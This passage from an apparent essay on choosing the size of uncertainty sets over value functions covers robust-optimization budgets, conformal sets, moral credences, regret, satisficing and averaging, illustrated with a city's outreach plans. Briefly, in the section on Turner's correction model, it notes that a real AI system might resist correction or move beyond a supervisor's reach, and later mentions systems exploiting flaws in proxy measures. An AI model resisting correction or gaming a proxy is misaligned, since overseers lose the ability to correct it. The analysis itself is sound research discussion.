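The resulting set can be surprisingly small. Suppose there are 200 weights and each is off by its full d_j, up or down. Every combination of errors then lies at a distance of √200, or about 14.1, from the nominal weights, so a set of radius 3.03 contains none of them. The plan still fails less than 1 percent of the time, because independent errors mostly cancel in the sum. Hong, Huang and Lam (2017) note in *Learning-based Robust Optimization* that a set does not have to contain most of the possible values to give a guarantee. But an admissible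 set is supposed to contain the value functions that the designers have not ruled out, and sizing it by this rule could exclude all of them.

Bertsimas and Sim's budget Γ leads to a similar bound. Their set includes every combination of errors within a distance of Γ/√n from the nominal weights (leaving aside errors too large to occur). Protecting a plan against their set is therefore at least as safe as protecting it against an ellipsoid of that radius, and replacing Ω with Γ/√n gives

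probability of failure ≤ exp(−Γ²/2n).

Bertsimas and Sim assume that the errors are independent and symmetric, so that each weight is as likely to be too high by a given amount as too low by that amount. With 200 uncertain coefficients, this simple bound requires a Γ of about 42.9 for a 1 percent risk. They also derived a tighter bound, which for 1 percent comes to roughly Γ = 1 + 2.33√n. Their table gives these budgets for keeping the risk under 1 percent:

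| Uncertain coefficients | Γ | Share of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 84% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |

A budget of 33.9 lets 33 coefficients take their worst values and a 34th move nine-tenths of the way to its own. With 200 coefficients, the planner gets nearly the same safety as with Soyster's method while guarding against only about a sixth of the possible deviations at once.

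### Few weights, and weights that move together

With five coefficients, the budget doesn't make the plan any less conservative. If each coefficient is independently equally likely to take its best or its worst value, all five take their worst values with probability 1/32, or about 3 percent. A planner who wants a risk below 1 percent therefore has to guard against that case too.

Value functions tend to have few weights. Zilberstein and colleagues used six measures to compare policies for allocating hearts, and six errors would all go the wrong way 1 time in 64, which is more than 1 percent. The council member who traded total health against gain to the worst off had only one uncertain weight, w. By Bertsimas and Sim's formula, the budget drops below full protection only when there are at least eight uncertain coefficients, and the reduction is large only when there are dozens.

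Reward functions in AI can have far more weights than this, but then the assumption of independence becomes the problem. If the weights must add up to 1, raising one means lowering others. A single outlook can also affect several weights. Someone who cares a lot about equality would probably put more weight on transplant rates for both disadvantaged groups in the heart study, and less on life-years gained per donor.

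Dependence between the errors can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose that one outlook drives all 200 weights, so that they all deviate in the same direction, and either direction is equally likely. The budget of 33.9, which should fail less than 1 percent of the time, then fails half the time. Even if each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.05, the same budget fails nearly a quarter of the time, assuming the total loss is roughly normally distributed.

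Bias has a similar effect. If each of the 200 weights is wrong in the harmful direction 60 percent of the time instead of 50, and the errors are otherwise independent, the budget of 33.9 fails about two times in three. The bound relies on errors cancelling, but small errors biased in the same direction add up.

Bertsimas and colleagues report a bound that holds even when the coefficients are dependent and requires only their means and covariances. If the set extends Δ standard deviations from the nominal values, the probability of failure is at most 1/(1 + Δ²). Limiting that probability to 1 percent then requires a Δ of about 9.95, more than three times the radius needed when the coefficients are independent.

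Someone still has to know the covariances. An investor can estimate them from past returns. A designer could estimate how weights vary together across the people in a survey, but that measures how people differ from one another, not how errors around a correct set of weights would vary together. The designer could also treat the outlook as the uncertain quantity and derive the weights from it. This represents the dependence faithfully but leaves only one or two uncertain numbers, and with so few the planner needs full protection anyway.

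### Learning the size from data

Planners with enough data can avoid some of these assumptions. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) builds the uncertainty set from a confidence region, which contains the probability distributions that a statistical test finds compatible with the data. The set shrinks as data accumulate. Hong and colleagues use part of the data to choose the set's shape and hold out the rest to choose its size. To be 95 percent confident that the set covers at least 99 percent of future cases, they need at least 299 held-out observations, however many uncertain parameters there are. Conformal prediction, a closely related method that is now popular, also uses held-out data. The planner records how far off a forecasting model was on each held-out case and makes the set just large enough to have covered, say, 90 percent of them. According to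 *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), this works for any forecasting model as long as the data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) relies on the same condition.

All these methods need samples of whatever is uncertain. A retailer who wants to cover next month's demand can test a set against actual demand in past months that were not used to construct it. The city could test a set of weights in a similar way, by surveying the judgments of 299 more residents chosen at random. If all of their weights fall inside the set (leaving aside noise in their answers), the city can be 95 percent confident that the set covers at least 99 percent of residents.

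A set that covers most residents' weights would be useful for predicting what residents will object to, but nobody has a sample of correct weights to test the set against. If nearly everyone in the city gave too little weight to the health of prisoners, the set could cover 99 percent of residents and still contain no acceptable value function.

Researchers who train AI systems on people's preferences already use confidence regions. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs an ellipsoid around the estimated weights of a reward function, and this ellipsoid contains the true weights with high probability. The ellipsoid grows with the required confidence. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also places an ellipsoid around the estimated weights and optimizes the system for the worst-case reward function inside it. Both papers assume there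 is a single true set of weights.

Even on that assumption, the theory does not always settle the size of the set. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses a formula for the size of the confidence region that includes a constant chosen by trial. The researchers compared 1, 5 and 10, and chose 5 because 1 gave a region too narrow to offer much protection and 10 made the system too cautious. To measure how far the system fell short in each case, they had to know the reward function it ought to serve. Researchers can specify that function in a simulation, but not for a city with a real dispute about values.

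Someone also has to choose the tolerable risk. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, observe that planners often choose the level of robustness ad hoc, and that conformal methods still require them to fix the coverage in advance. They estimate the probability of failure and the regret together for different settings, so that planners can see how much regret they would accept for more safety. These estimates again depend on data about the uncertain quantity.

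### What the percentage refers to

A 1 percent risk for a bridge can mean that the load exceeds the limit on about one day in a hundred. The correct weight on total health does not change from day to day, so if it lies outside the set today, it will lie outside the set at every council meeting. Over 10,000 decisions, the city may have no failures or the same failure repeatedly, but it should not expect about 100 scattered failures.

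Engineers also deal with fixed unknowns, such as the strength of the steel in a particular bridge. But they can test other bars from the same mill and use the frequencies they observe. To do the same for values, a designer would need similar cases in which the correct value function eventually became known.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) shows the extent to which frequencies can be used in AI. It studies reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training, and defines risk as the probability that training produces a system no better than the one it started from. In its mathematical model, each score is the true reward plus a normally distributed error. The paper illustrates this with three possible responses, where the worst response gets the highest but least reliable score. In 39 percent of cases,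 a method that ignored the scores' reliability did worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15 percent for a method that gave less weight to unreliable scores.

Banerjee and colleagues also trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten still disagreed, typically with a standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 20. The disagreement was smaller when the models compared two responses, and almost disappeared on reasoning questions. The training can be repeated, so this spread reflects a real frequency. It measures how much the training process varies, but all ten models could share a mistake from the data.

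The paper also lists "diversity of opinions" among the sources of noise in scores that people supply directly. Averaging over more people should help if they are making errors about one true reward. But if some residents hold v1 and others hold v2, averaging gives a precise estimate of a blend that may not be anyone's value function. The formula for risk gives no way to tell these situations apart, so the designers have to decide which one they are in before they use it.

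### Shares of a population

If the set represents disagreement among people, designers can replace the missing frequencies with population shares. Suppose that 60 percent of the city's residents hold v1 (total health), 30 percent hold v2 (gain to the worst off) and 10 percent hold v3 (freedom from interference). A designer who wants the set to cover a given share of residents, and adds the most popular value functions first, gets these results:

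| Required coverage | Value functions in the set | Minimax regret chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | v1 | E (broad) |
| Over 60% and up to 90% | v1, v2 | M (mixed) |
| Over 90% | v1, v2, v3 | T (targeted) |

Requiring 90 percent coverage, an ordinary target in statistics, removes v3 from the set and changes the choice from T to M. The choice changes in the same way under maximin.

The uncovered 10 percent are the same residents at every decision, unlike a retailer's months of unusual demand, so the coverage target works as a voting rule. If the city instead left out a random tenth of its residents each time, some holders of v3 would almost certainly remain, v3 would stay in the set, and the system would keep choosing T. The 90 percent target changes the decision only because it always excludes the same people.

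It is also a strange voting rule. If v3's share rises from 10 to 11 percent and v1's falls to 59, v1 and v2 no longer cover 90 percent, so the system has to include v3 and switches from M to T. The holders of v3 have no influence on the worst case until v3 enters the set. After that they have as much influence as the majority, and a further increase in their numbers adds nothing.

Some rules of good statistical practice also look different when the observations are people. Hong and colleagues prefer a set whose coverage is close to the target, because covering more than necessary makes decisions overcautious. If the target is 70 percent, v1 and v3 together meet it exactly, while v1 and v2 together exceed it by 20 points. A designer who followed this preference would leave out the 30 percent who hold v2 and keep the 10 percent who hold v3. Hong and colleagues also suggest shaping a set by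 discarding the observations furthest from the center. In a survey with 26 respondents, like the one on heart allocation, a 90 percent target would let the designer discard two people, and this method would pick the two with the most unusual views.

A city might still want some threshold. Several countries keep parties with less than a few percent of the vote out of parliament, and defend this by saying it makes governments easier to form. The council could similarly argue that a value function held by a handful of residents should not decide the outreach plan for everyone. That argument is about fairness and workable government, so it is no reason to prefer 90, 95 or 99 percent, which statisticians chose for other purposes.

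The share of people who hold a value function is also not the probability that it is correct. If 60 percent of residents hold v1, it does not follow that v1 has a 60 percent chance of being right. Widespread agreement may be some evidence for v1, but how much depends on how many of those residents reached their view independently.

### Credences over value functions

Designers who think that one value function is correct, but don't know which one, can use their own degrees of belief to size the set. A designer with a credence of 0.6 in v1, 0.3 in v2 and 0.1 in v3 could keep adding functions until the total reached at least 0.95, which would include all three.

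Critics may object that such probabilities have no meaning. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli asks which standard interpretations of probability could apply to a claim such as "utilitarianism is true". Frequencies seem not to apply, because a basic moral claim is either always true or never true. Objective chances would all be 0 or 1, because these claims, if true, are necessarily true. Probabilities based on evidence run into a similar difficulty if evidence works by ruling out ways the world could be, since a necessary truth holds in all of them.

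Credences avoid these problems, because people can be more or less confident in a moral view. Sepielli thinks that confidence alone is not quite enough, because we would not excuse a Nazi for terrible acts on the grounds that he was very confident in the morality behind them. It seems that the confidence must also be reasonable. The same concern applies to the size of a set. A designer who was 99 percent sure of v1 could meet a 95 percent target with v1 alone, even if the reasons for being so sure were poor.

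Sepielli therefore defends what he calls epistemic probabilities. On this account, a person who says that a view is 70 percent likely is expressing a degree of confidence, not reporting a fact about their own mind, and the statement can be mistaken. Some considerations seem to make a moral view more likely without proving it. For example, if philosophers are right to favor simpler theories, utilitarianism's simplicity counts somewhat in its favor. Sepielli admits that every truth has a probability of 1 relative to all the facts, so we need some principled way to say which facts to set aside. For a coin toss we can set aside facts about the future, but moral truths are not tied to a time, and if people can in principle work all of them out by reasoning, it is unclear which ones count as inaccessible. He suggests that some moral knowledge may be harder to acquire, but does not develop the idea.

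A simpler defense of credences about values is that people use the same decision theory for uncertainty about the weather and about elections, so perhaps moral uncertainty needs no separate theory either. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes this argument to MacAskill and Ord and calls the resulting position the Analogical View. Credences about values do seem as legitimate as other subjective probabilities. Planners also use subjective probabilities when they have no relevant data, and we don't consider their plans meaningless as a result.

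Some parts of the sizing rules would work if designers accepted credences. The first step of the derivation requires only a probability distribution, which credences provide. The third step becomes easier to satisfy because designers can use their own average as the nominal weight, so the errors they expect average zero. Coverage also becomes meaningful, since someone who is 95 percent confident that the set contains the correct value function should be at least 95 percent confident that the plan will achieve its guaranteed score. Designers can build such a set without deciding how a point of v1 compares with a point of v2, but they will need a common scale later if they use maximin or minimax regret.

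A designer's credences about the weights are still not independent, because a designer who became convinced that equality matters more than they had thought would revise several weights at once. The bounds that let 200 coefficients share a budget of 33.9 require independence, so they still don't apply. Using credences also rules out checking a 95 percent guarantee against held-out results, so the guarantee would reflect only the designers' own confidence.

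The size of the set also depends on how the designers divide up the possibilities. Suppose they notice that v2 comes in four slightly different versions and split its credence of 0.3 equally, giving each version 0.075. If they then add functions from most to least likely until the total credence reaches 0.9, they will include v1, v3 and three of the four versions of v2. Before the split, they reached the same target without v3, and the system chose M. Now the set includes v3 and the system chooses T, although nobody has changed their mind. A designer who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that none of the listed functions is correct cannot reach 95 percent coverage even by including all of them.

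None of this helps a council that does not regard v1 and v2 as rival hypotheses, because it cannot assign a probability to v1 being correct.

Even where credences make sense, coverage does not account for how much is at stake. Makins notes that people wear seat belts although they think a crash is unlikely, because a crash would be much worse than a little inconvenience. The chance of a crash on any one trip is far below 1 percent, so a driver who planned only for the most likely 99 percent of trips would not wear a seat belt.

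Makins also describes a lottery winner who is choosing between giving to a charity and giving to their family. Under one moral view, the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. Under another, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in these views, the expected scores are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. The charity would have the higher expected score as long as the credence in the first view was above about 2 percent. A set with 95 percent coverage would drop that view if its credence fell below 5 percent, and the money would go to the family. This may appeal to those who worry about unlikely theories taking over every decision, a problem that Makins calls "swamping". But when the credence is between about 2 and 5 percent, giving to the family avoids a loss of 20 points under the second view at the risk of a loss of 990 under the first.

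## Sizing the set by cost, regret, targets and unresolved comparisons

Designers can choose the size of a set of value functions without knowing how likely it is to contain the right one. They can base the size on how much they lose by enlarging the set, how much they might regret a choice, whether a plan is good enough under every value function in the set, or how many comparisons the set leaves unresolved.

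### The price curve

A planner can solve the protected problem for many set sizes and plot the price of robustness against size. If scores are linear in the unknown parameters and the set grows evenly around the nominal values, the price never falls as the set grows. The planner can then stop enlarging the set when more protection no longer seems worth the increase in price. For the arm of elastic bars, the price was only a quarter of one percent when the set allowed stray loads a tenth as large as the main load, so there was little reason to choose a smaller set.

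The planner measures this loss at the nominal values, but the city may not have a nominal value function. The table shows the minimax-regret plan as the set grows, and the percentage by which its score falls short of the best plan's under each value function.

| Set | Choice | Loss under v1 | Loss under v2 | Loss under v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | E (broad) | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| v1, v2 | M (mixed) | 20% | 30% | 90% |
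| v1, v2, v3 | T (targeted) | 40% | 0% | 80% |

Adding v3 (freedom from interference) raises the loss from 20 to 40 percent for anyone who judges by total health, but cuts it from 30 percent to zero for anyone who judges by gain to the worst off. This happens because T scores highest of the three kinds of outreach under v3 and is also the best plan under v2.

The loss from adding a value function also depends on the order in which designers add them. If they add v3 to v1 before considering v2, the minimax-regret choice moves straight from E to T, and adding v3 appears to lower the score under v1 by 40 points instead of 20.

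A council could compare all three curves to see which value functions do worse with each addition, but it could not decide from the curves alone where to stop. Going from two members to three lowers v1 by 20 points and raises v2 by 30 and v3 by 10, and the council would need a common scale to judge whether that is worthwhile.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, avoid choosing a set size. Their method is meant for planners whose best guess comes from a machine learning model that is usually accurate but gives no useful bound on its error. For each set size, they measure how far a decision's worst case falls short of the best worst case that any decision could guarantee at that size. They then choose the decision whose largest shortfall across all sizes is smallest.

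The city can try this with the lowest score of each plan as the set grows from v1:

| Set | E | T | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| v1, v2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| v1, v2, v3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

M is never more than 2 points below the best guarantee, while T is 4 points below it when the set contains only v1, so the method selects M. But if the sets grow from v2, T is never more than 1 point below the best guarantee, while M is 3 points below it when the set contains only v2, so the method selects T. It also selects T if the sets grow from v1 and the city measures the shortfall as a percentage of the best guarantee, because M then falls 50 percent short on the full set. Kurtz and van Parys acknowledge that how to measure the shortfall is a matter of judgment. Their method removes the need to choose a set size, but only if the city already has a best guess.

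### Stopping when the regret is acceptable

Designers can instead keep asking questions until the largest possible regret is small enough to accept. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies this idea to systems that make a series of decisions and receive a reward for each action in each situation. The designers start with only an upper and a lower limit for each reward. Each time, they ask whether one reward is at least as high as the midpoint between its limits, so either answer halves the interval.

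The program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, given the answers so far. If that regret is δ, no other policy can outperform it by more than δ under any reward function still in the set. The designers can stop when they find δ acceptable.

Regan and Boutilier compared this procedure with one based on maximin, using 20 random problems with 50 rewards each and a simulated user who answered every question correctly. The most successful version asked about rewards that were both uncertain and important to the current policy or its strongest competing policy. Its maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the intervals still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval each time cut the total width to 15.6 percent of the original but reduced regret more slowly.

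The regret-based policies came much closer than the maximin policies to the best policy under the true rewards. After the first few questions, the most successful regret-based procedure even had a better worst case than the maximin procedures, because its questions were more informative. In a second test, on dividing computing resources between two servers, it reduced regret almost to zero after 200 questions, and its questions covered only 12 percent of the 900 rewards, compared with about 68 percent for the maximin procedure.

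These results suggest that designers should care less about how wide a set is than about what could go wrong because of it. A wide set can be harmless if all its members favor nearly the same policy. But this holds only for the policies available at the time, which is why Zilberstein and colleagues preferred a close estimate of the weights people use in allocating hearts.

It is wrong to delete a value function just because doing so brings regret within the tolerance. Suppose the city will accept a regret of at most 4 points. With all three value functions in the set, the smallest maximum regret is 8, and removing v3 brings it down to 3. Regan and Boutilier's method removes a reward function from the set only when someone's answer contradicts it. If v3 is in the set because some residents hold it, no answer will contradict it, and the regret of 8 reflects a real conflict between the residents.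 Deleting v3 would lower the calculated regret without making those residents any better off.

Adding a better option to the menu can reduce the regret without removing anyone's values from the set. Suppose the staff devise an opt-in version of the mixed plan that scores 7, 6 and 7 under the three value functions. Its regrets are 3, 4 and 3, so the full set now meets the tolerance. A designer who treats high regret only as a sign that the set is too large would miss this solution.

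A decision with low regret can still protect poorly against the worst case. In an example from Kurtz and van Parys, a planner must place a delivery hub without knowing exactly where future customers will be. At every set size, the location with the smallest maximum regret had a higher worst-case cost than the location chosen by trusting the forecast. Minimax regret counts a missed gain in a favorable case as heavily as an avoidable loss in a bad one, so it can give up protection for possible gains. Planners who mainly want to avoid disasters should also check the worst case.

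### Proportional regret and its limit

The tolerance of 4 points also assumes that a point means the same thing under each value function. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes this objection to Regan and Boutilier's measure: if a policy has a regret of 1 under some reward function, it has a regret of 10 when every reward is ten times as large, although the best policy is still the same. Dividing the regret by the best possible score removes the unit, but the result still changes if someone adds a constant to all the rewards. Turner therefore divides by the whole range of possible scores:

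proportional regret = (best score − score achieved) / (best score − worst score).

Proportional regret is always between 0 and 1, and changing the units or the zero point does not affect it. The losses in the first table above are already proportional regrets, because each value function gives its worst plan a score of 0. Proportional regret is a form of range normalization, so it depends on the menu.

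Turner then proves a limit on what any policy can achieve if it cannot learn more about the true reward function. Suppose the set contains a reward function and its reverse, which ranks everything the opposite way. A policy with proportional regret p under the first has 1 − p under the second (0.3 becomes 0.7, for example), because gains under one are losses under the other. One of the two is always at least 0.5, so in the worst case every policy loses at least half of the value at stake. The earlier bound from Everitt and colleagues also involved a factor of a half, but it applied to regret in points rather than proportional regret.

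Even a fairly narrow set can contain such a pair. Turner shows that the limit applies whenever the set allows the reward in every situation to vary independently between the same two numbers, as long as the system has a meaningful choice to make. If those numbers were 5 and 5.01, the designer would know every reward to within a hundredth of a point and the absolute regret would be very small, but the proportional regret would still be at least 50 percent. Using proportional regret removes the arbitrary units, but it also removes the information about how much is at stake. A tolerance of, say, 20 percent could therefore force designers to keep asking about differences that nobody cares about.

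Later correction can improve on the limit. In Turner's model, a supervisor learns the true reward function after t steps and switches the system to the best policy for it. If the system has stayed where it can return to its starting point within k steps, its proportional regret is at most

1 − g^(t + k),

where g is the discount factor, the weight that a reward one step later has relative to the same reward now. With g at 0.99, a correction after 10 steps and a 5-step return, the bound is about 14 percent, even if the set contains every possible reward function. If the two together take 70 steps, it rises to about 51 percent.

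If the system's first move cannot be undone, correction may be useless. Turner also admits that the model is optimistic, because a real system might resist correction or move beyond the supervisor's reach. Still, the result gives designers a reason to match the size of the set to how easily they can reverse a decision. The city can tolerate much more disagreement about a three-month trial than about selling its clinics.

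### Targets instead of sizes

A planner can also start by asking what result would be good enough. In robust satisficing, a method introduced by Long, Sim and Zhou, the planner sets a target τ (tau) and does not choose a set size. As Kurtz and van Parys present it, with scores in place of costs, the method looks for the decision with the smallest k for which

f(x, u) ≥ τ − k · d(u, û) for every possible u,

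where û is the nominal value and d is the distance from it. The decision must meet the target if the nominal value is correct. If the nominal value is wrong, the score may fall short, but only in proportion to the error, and k measures how quickly it does so.

Suppose the city treats v1 as nominal. With a target of 8, only E and M qualify, and M has the smaller k because it scores higher than E under both v2 and v3. With a target of 6, T also qualifies, and it has the smallest k because it misses the target only under v3, and by less than M or E. Lowering the target from 8 to 6 therefore changes the choice from M to T, regardless of the distances between the value functions.

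Choosing a target has much the same effect as choosing a set size. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes how planners can rewrite classical robust problems to find the largest uncertainty set for which a given target can still be met. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under certain conditions on the shape of the problem, at least one robust satisficing solution also solves the protected problem for some set size. In the delivery hub example, a target cost 4 percent above the lowest cost for the forecast led to the same location as a set of radius 0.1. A target is easier to discuss, because a council member with no opinion about a radius of 0.1 may well know whether a 4 percent higher cost is acceptable.

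Operations researchers usually have something to base the target on. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022) sets it relative to the result the planner would expect if the prediction were correct. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) describes earlier studies that used cross-validation, which means trying several targets and keeping the one that works best on data held back for testing. When those studies chose both targets and set sizes this way, robust satisficing generally did better than robust optimization. But the city has no held-back sample of correct value functions, and without an agreed nominal value function, it has no expected result to base a target on.

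Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is a similar approach for cases in which nobody knows how wrong the best guess might be. As Ben-Haim (2010) explains, the planner imagines a family of sets U(α) that grow outward from the best guess as α increases, usually without limit. The planner also sets a critical reward r, the lowest result they can accept. The robustness of a decision x is then

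the largest α for which f(x, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α),

and the planner prefers the decision with the greatest robustness.

The table of lowest scores applies this to the city, using sets that start with v1 alone and grow. If the city needs a score of at least 7, M meets the requirement for the set of v1 and v2, E meets it only for v1, and T never meets it. If the city needs only 2, T is the most robust, because only T meets the requirement for all three value functions.

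Ben-Haim uses a case of this kind to argue that info-gap theory differs from maximin. Suppose the city takes all three value functions seriously and needs a score of 7. Under maximin it chooses T, which guarantees only 2, whereas under info-gap theory it chooses M, which reaches 7 over part of the range. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer could describe the choice of M as maximin over a smaller set, but he argues that decision makers who believe the larger set is realistic should not change that belief just to get an acceptable guarantee.

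*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) objects that the theory can find only decisions that withstand small changes to the nominal value. Ben-Haim answers that the sets keep growing, so the analysis is not confined to small changes. This only partly answers the objection, because the sets still start from the best guess and a decision's robustness is measured only up to its first failure. If the city needs a score of 9, E is the only plan with any robustness when the sets start from v1, and T is the only one when they start from v2. Ben-Haim agrees that changing the best guess will usually change the decision.

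### Who sets the targets

The city does not need a nominal value function if it gives each value function its own target. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* allows a separate target for each objective, measures how badly a decision might miss each one, and minimizes a weighted total. In a simpler version, a plan must meet every target. Only T meets targets of 6 for v1, 6 for v2 and 2 for v3, because E misses the target for v2, M misses the one for v3, and N misses those for v1 and v2.

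This version does not need a common scale, since anyone who multiplies v2's scores by ten can multiply its target by ten too. It also makes membership of the set a matter of degree. Giving v3 a target of 2 offers the residents who hold it some protection without letting them decide everything, whereas under maximin or minimax regret v3 is either in the set and moves the choice to T, or out of the set and has no influence.

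Small changes in the targets can have large effects. If the target for v3 falls to 1, M also passes, and the city needs another rule to choose between M and T. If the target rises to 3, no plan passes. Whoever sets the targets can therefore decide the outcome while appearing only to set minimum standards.

Ben-Haim suggests that a critical reward might come from a law, a financial duty or the requirements of stakeholders. A legal right to refuse medical contact, for example, could give the city a target for v3 that the designers did not invent. Stakeholders' requirements are harder to use, because if every group asks for the best score available to it, the targets are 10, 10 and 10, and no plan can meet all three.

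The council could try to be neutral by requiring the same percentage of the best score under every value function and raising that percentage until only one plan is left. This selects T, which reaches 20 percent under all three. But the procedure is maximin on scores that all run from 0 to 10, so it depends on that scale. Targets of 6, 6 and 2 express the judgment that a plan needn't do as well under v3 as under the others. The council may be able to defend that judgment, but it has to do so openly.

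Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing is plausible only because people tacitly assume probabilities that the method claims to do without. A decision that works over a wider range of possibilities may seem better because the truth is more likely to lie within a wider range. Ben-Haim even offers theorems showing that, under certain conditions, greater robustness goes with a greater probability of success, and presents them as a further reason to use the method.

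This worry is serious if v1, v2 and v3 are rival hypotheses about one true value function. It is much less serious if they belong to different groups of residents, because meeting all three targets then gives each group something it considers adequate. That is a reason to meet the targets even if nobody thinks any of the three value functions is probable.

### Counting unresolved comparisons

The rules so far compare amounts of loss or gain. A designer can also measure a set by how many pairs of options it leaves unranked under the unanimity rule. The city's four plans form six pairs. With v1 alone, none are unranked. Adding v2 leaves three unranked, because v1 and v2 agree only that E, T and M are each better than N. Adding v3 leaves all six unranked. Like the unanimity rule, this measure doesn't require the value functions to share a common scale.

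This number affects staff workload if the system hands unresolved choices to people, as Ruth Chang recommends. A department that can settle only a few such cases a week might limit the set so that the system refers no more than that. The limit would keep the workload manageable, but it would not show that the excluded value functions were unacceptable, since doubling the staff would not give the department better reasons to admit v3.

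The count also depends on the menu. If the city removes N, the remaining plans form three pairs, and v1 and v2 disagree about all of them. Adding v3 then leaves the count unchanged, so by this measure nothing is lost by including it. Duplicates distort the measure by lowering the unresolved share. With the twelve leaflet versions of E from earlier, there are 105 pairs, and v1 and v2 leave 25 of them unresolved. The share falls from 50 to 24 percent because v1 and v2 correctly assign the same value to every leaflet color.

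Two sets that leave the same number of pairs unresolved can express very different values. The set of v2 and v3 also ranks three of the six pairs, but it puts T above M and M above E, and leaves N unranked against all three. A council that limited the number of unresolved pairs to three would have no reason to prefer the set of v1 and v2 to this one.

When the set describes incomplete values, a better rule is for it to leave unranked exactly the pairs that people themselves cannot rank. If council members all agree that any outreach is better than none, and still cannot rank E, T and M after careful discussion, the set of v1 and v2 fits their view exactly. The designers must ask about particular pairs, because the number of unranked pairs is not enough. They should also ask about plans outside the present menu and about gambles, since many different sets give the same comparisons among any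 four plans.

### Dropping members that never change the decision

Before enlarging the set, designers can check whether each current member affects the choice by removing the value functions one at a time and solving the problem again. With all three in the set, the minimax-regret choice is T. It stays T when v1 or v2 is removed but changes to M when v3 is removed.

The city can drop either v1 or v2 without changing its choice, but dropping both would leave only v3 and move the choice to N. Designers therefore have to remove members one at a time and repeat the check after each removal.

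Some members are safe to drop on any menu. Regan and Boutilier note that when the set is a solid shape with flat sides, only its corners can determine the largest regret. Every other member is a weighted average of the corners, like the earlier blends of v1 and v2, which made no difference except under Levi's rule. A member that is irrelevant only to the current menu could matter on a later one, so designers would do better to set it aside with a note than to delete it.

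Whether a member is idle also depends on the decision rule. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train AI agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and point out that some partners may be so unhelpful that no policy does well with them. Such a partner can determine the maximin result by itself, because every policy gets its lowest score with that partner. It has no effect on minimax regret, because every policy has zero regret when none can do better. Similarly, a value function that gave all four of the city's plans a score of 0 would make them tie under maximin, but the city could ignore it under minimax regret.

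### Averaging instead of taking the worst case

v3 causes difficulty only because a single member of the set can determine the worst case. A weighted average avoids this problem. With weights of 65 percent on v1 and 35 percent on v2, the city chooses M. If v3 receives 5 percent and the other weights shrink in proportion, M still comes first, with a score of 7.32 to T's 7.13. The weight on v3 would have to exceed 20 percent before T overtook M, and reach about 48 percent before the city chose no outreach. Designers who average can include an unlikely value function with little effect on the decision, so they have less need of a sizing rule.

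Stuart Armstrong gives a more general argument for maximizing the average of several utility functions rather than their minimum. He says that anyone who prefers the minimum should have a good reason to expect it to work better, and that they can build this reason into the utility functions and then maximize the average. This also lets them trade caution against other benefits.

One of Armstrong's examples has a trillion trillion conditions, exactly one of which is essential. A planner who takes the minimum treats every condition as essential and will not risk any of them for any benefit. A planner who averages can accept a small risk in return for a large gain, because each condition has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of being essential.

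*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* works through a longer example of an agent that must divide a budget among 1,005 variables. The agent knows people care about five of them. People also care about 100 of the other thousand, but the agent does not know which. Some of those thousand are "stiff", meaning that raising them to a given level takes 40 times as much money.

An agent that maximizes the average of the five known variables puts all its resources into them. If it maximizes the expected average of all 105 variables that matter, it puts some resources into the rest but almost none into the stiff ones. If the designers believe that an outcome is only as good as its worst important feature, they can define utility as the lowest of the 105 variables and have the agent maximize its expected value. With only a few stiff variables, the agent gambles that none of them matters. With 40,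 at least one almost certainly does, so the agent acts cautiously and protects all 1,005 variables while still maximizing expected utility.

A mathematical connection partly supports Armstrong. Villin and colleagues use the fact that the worst case over a set of possibilities is also the worst case over all probability distributions on them. If the planner may randomize, the maximin choice also maximizes the average value under one distribution, the least favorable one. For the city's v1 and v2, this distribution gives v1 a probability of 60 percent. T and M then both average 7.6, which is also the value the city could guarantee by randomizing between them. So a worst-case planner behaves as if they held a definite view about how likely v1 is.

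This view is strange because it depends on which plans are available. If the city removes M, the least favorable distribution puts 67 percent on v1 instead of 60, although nobody has learned anything about total health. Adopting the 60 percent and averaging also isn't enough for a planner to get the guarantee, because T is then one of the two best plans, but choosing it outright guarantees only 6.

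Averaging also has problems when the weights are wrong. Abram Demski had earlier suggested that a probability distribution over objectives could solve part of the problem of systems exploiting flaws in a proxy measure, but he retracted this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The *AISC team report* explains that the ideal distribution is out of reach in practice because the probabilities are very hard to specify and because a system that optimizes strongly tends to move toward options its designers have little data about, where the result depends most on the probabilities they assumed. Armstrong's example also relies on a list of every variable that people might care about, and he admits that drawing up such a list is a challenge.

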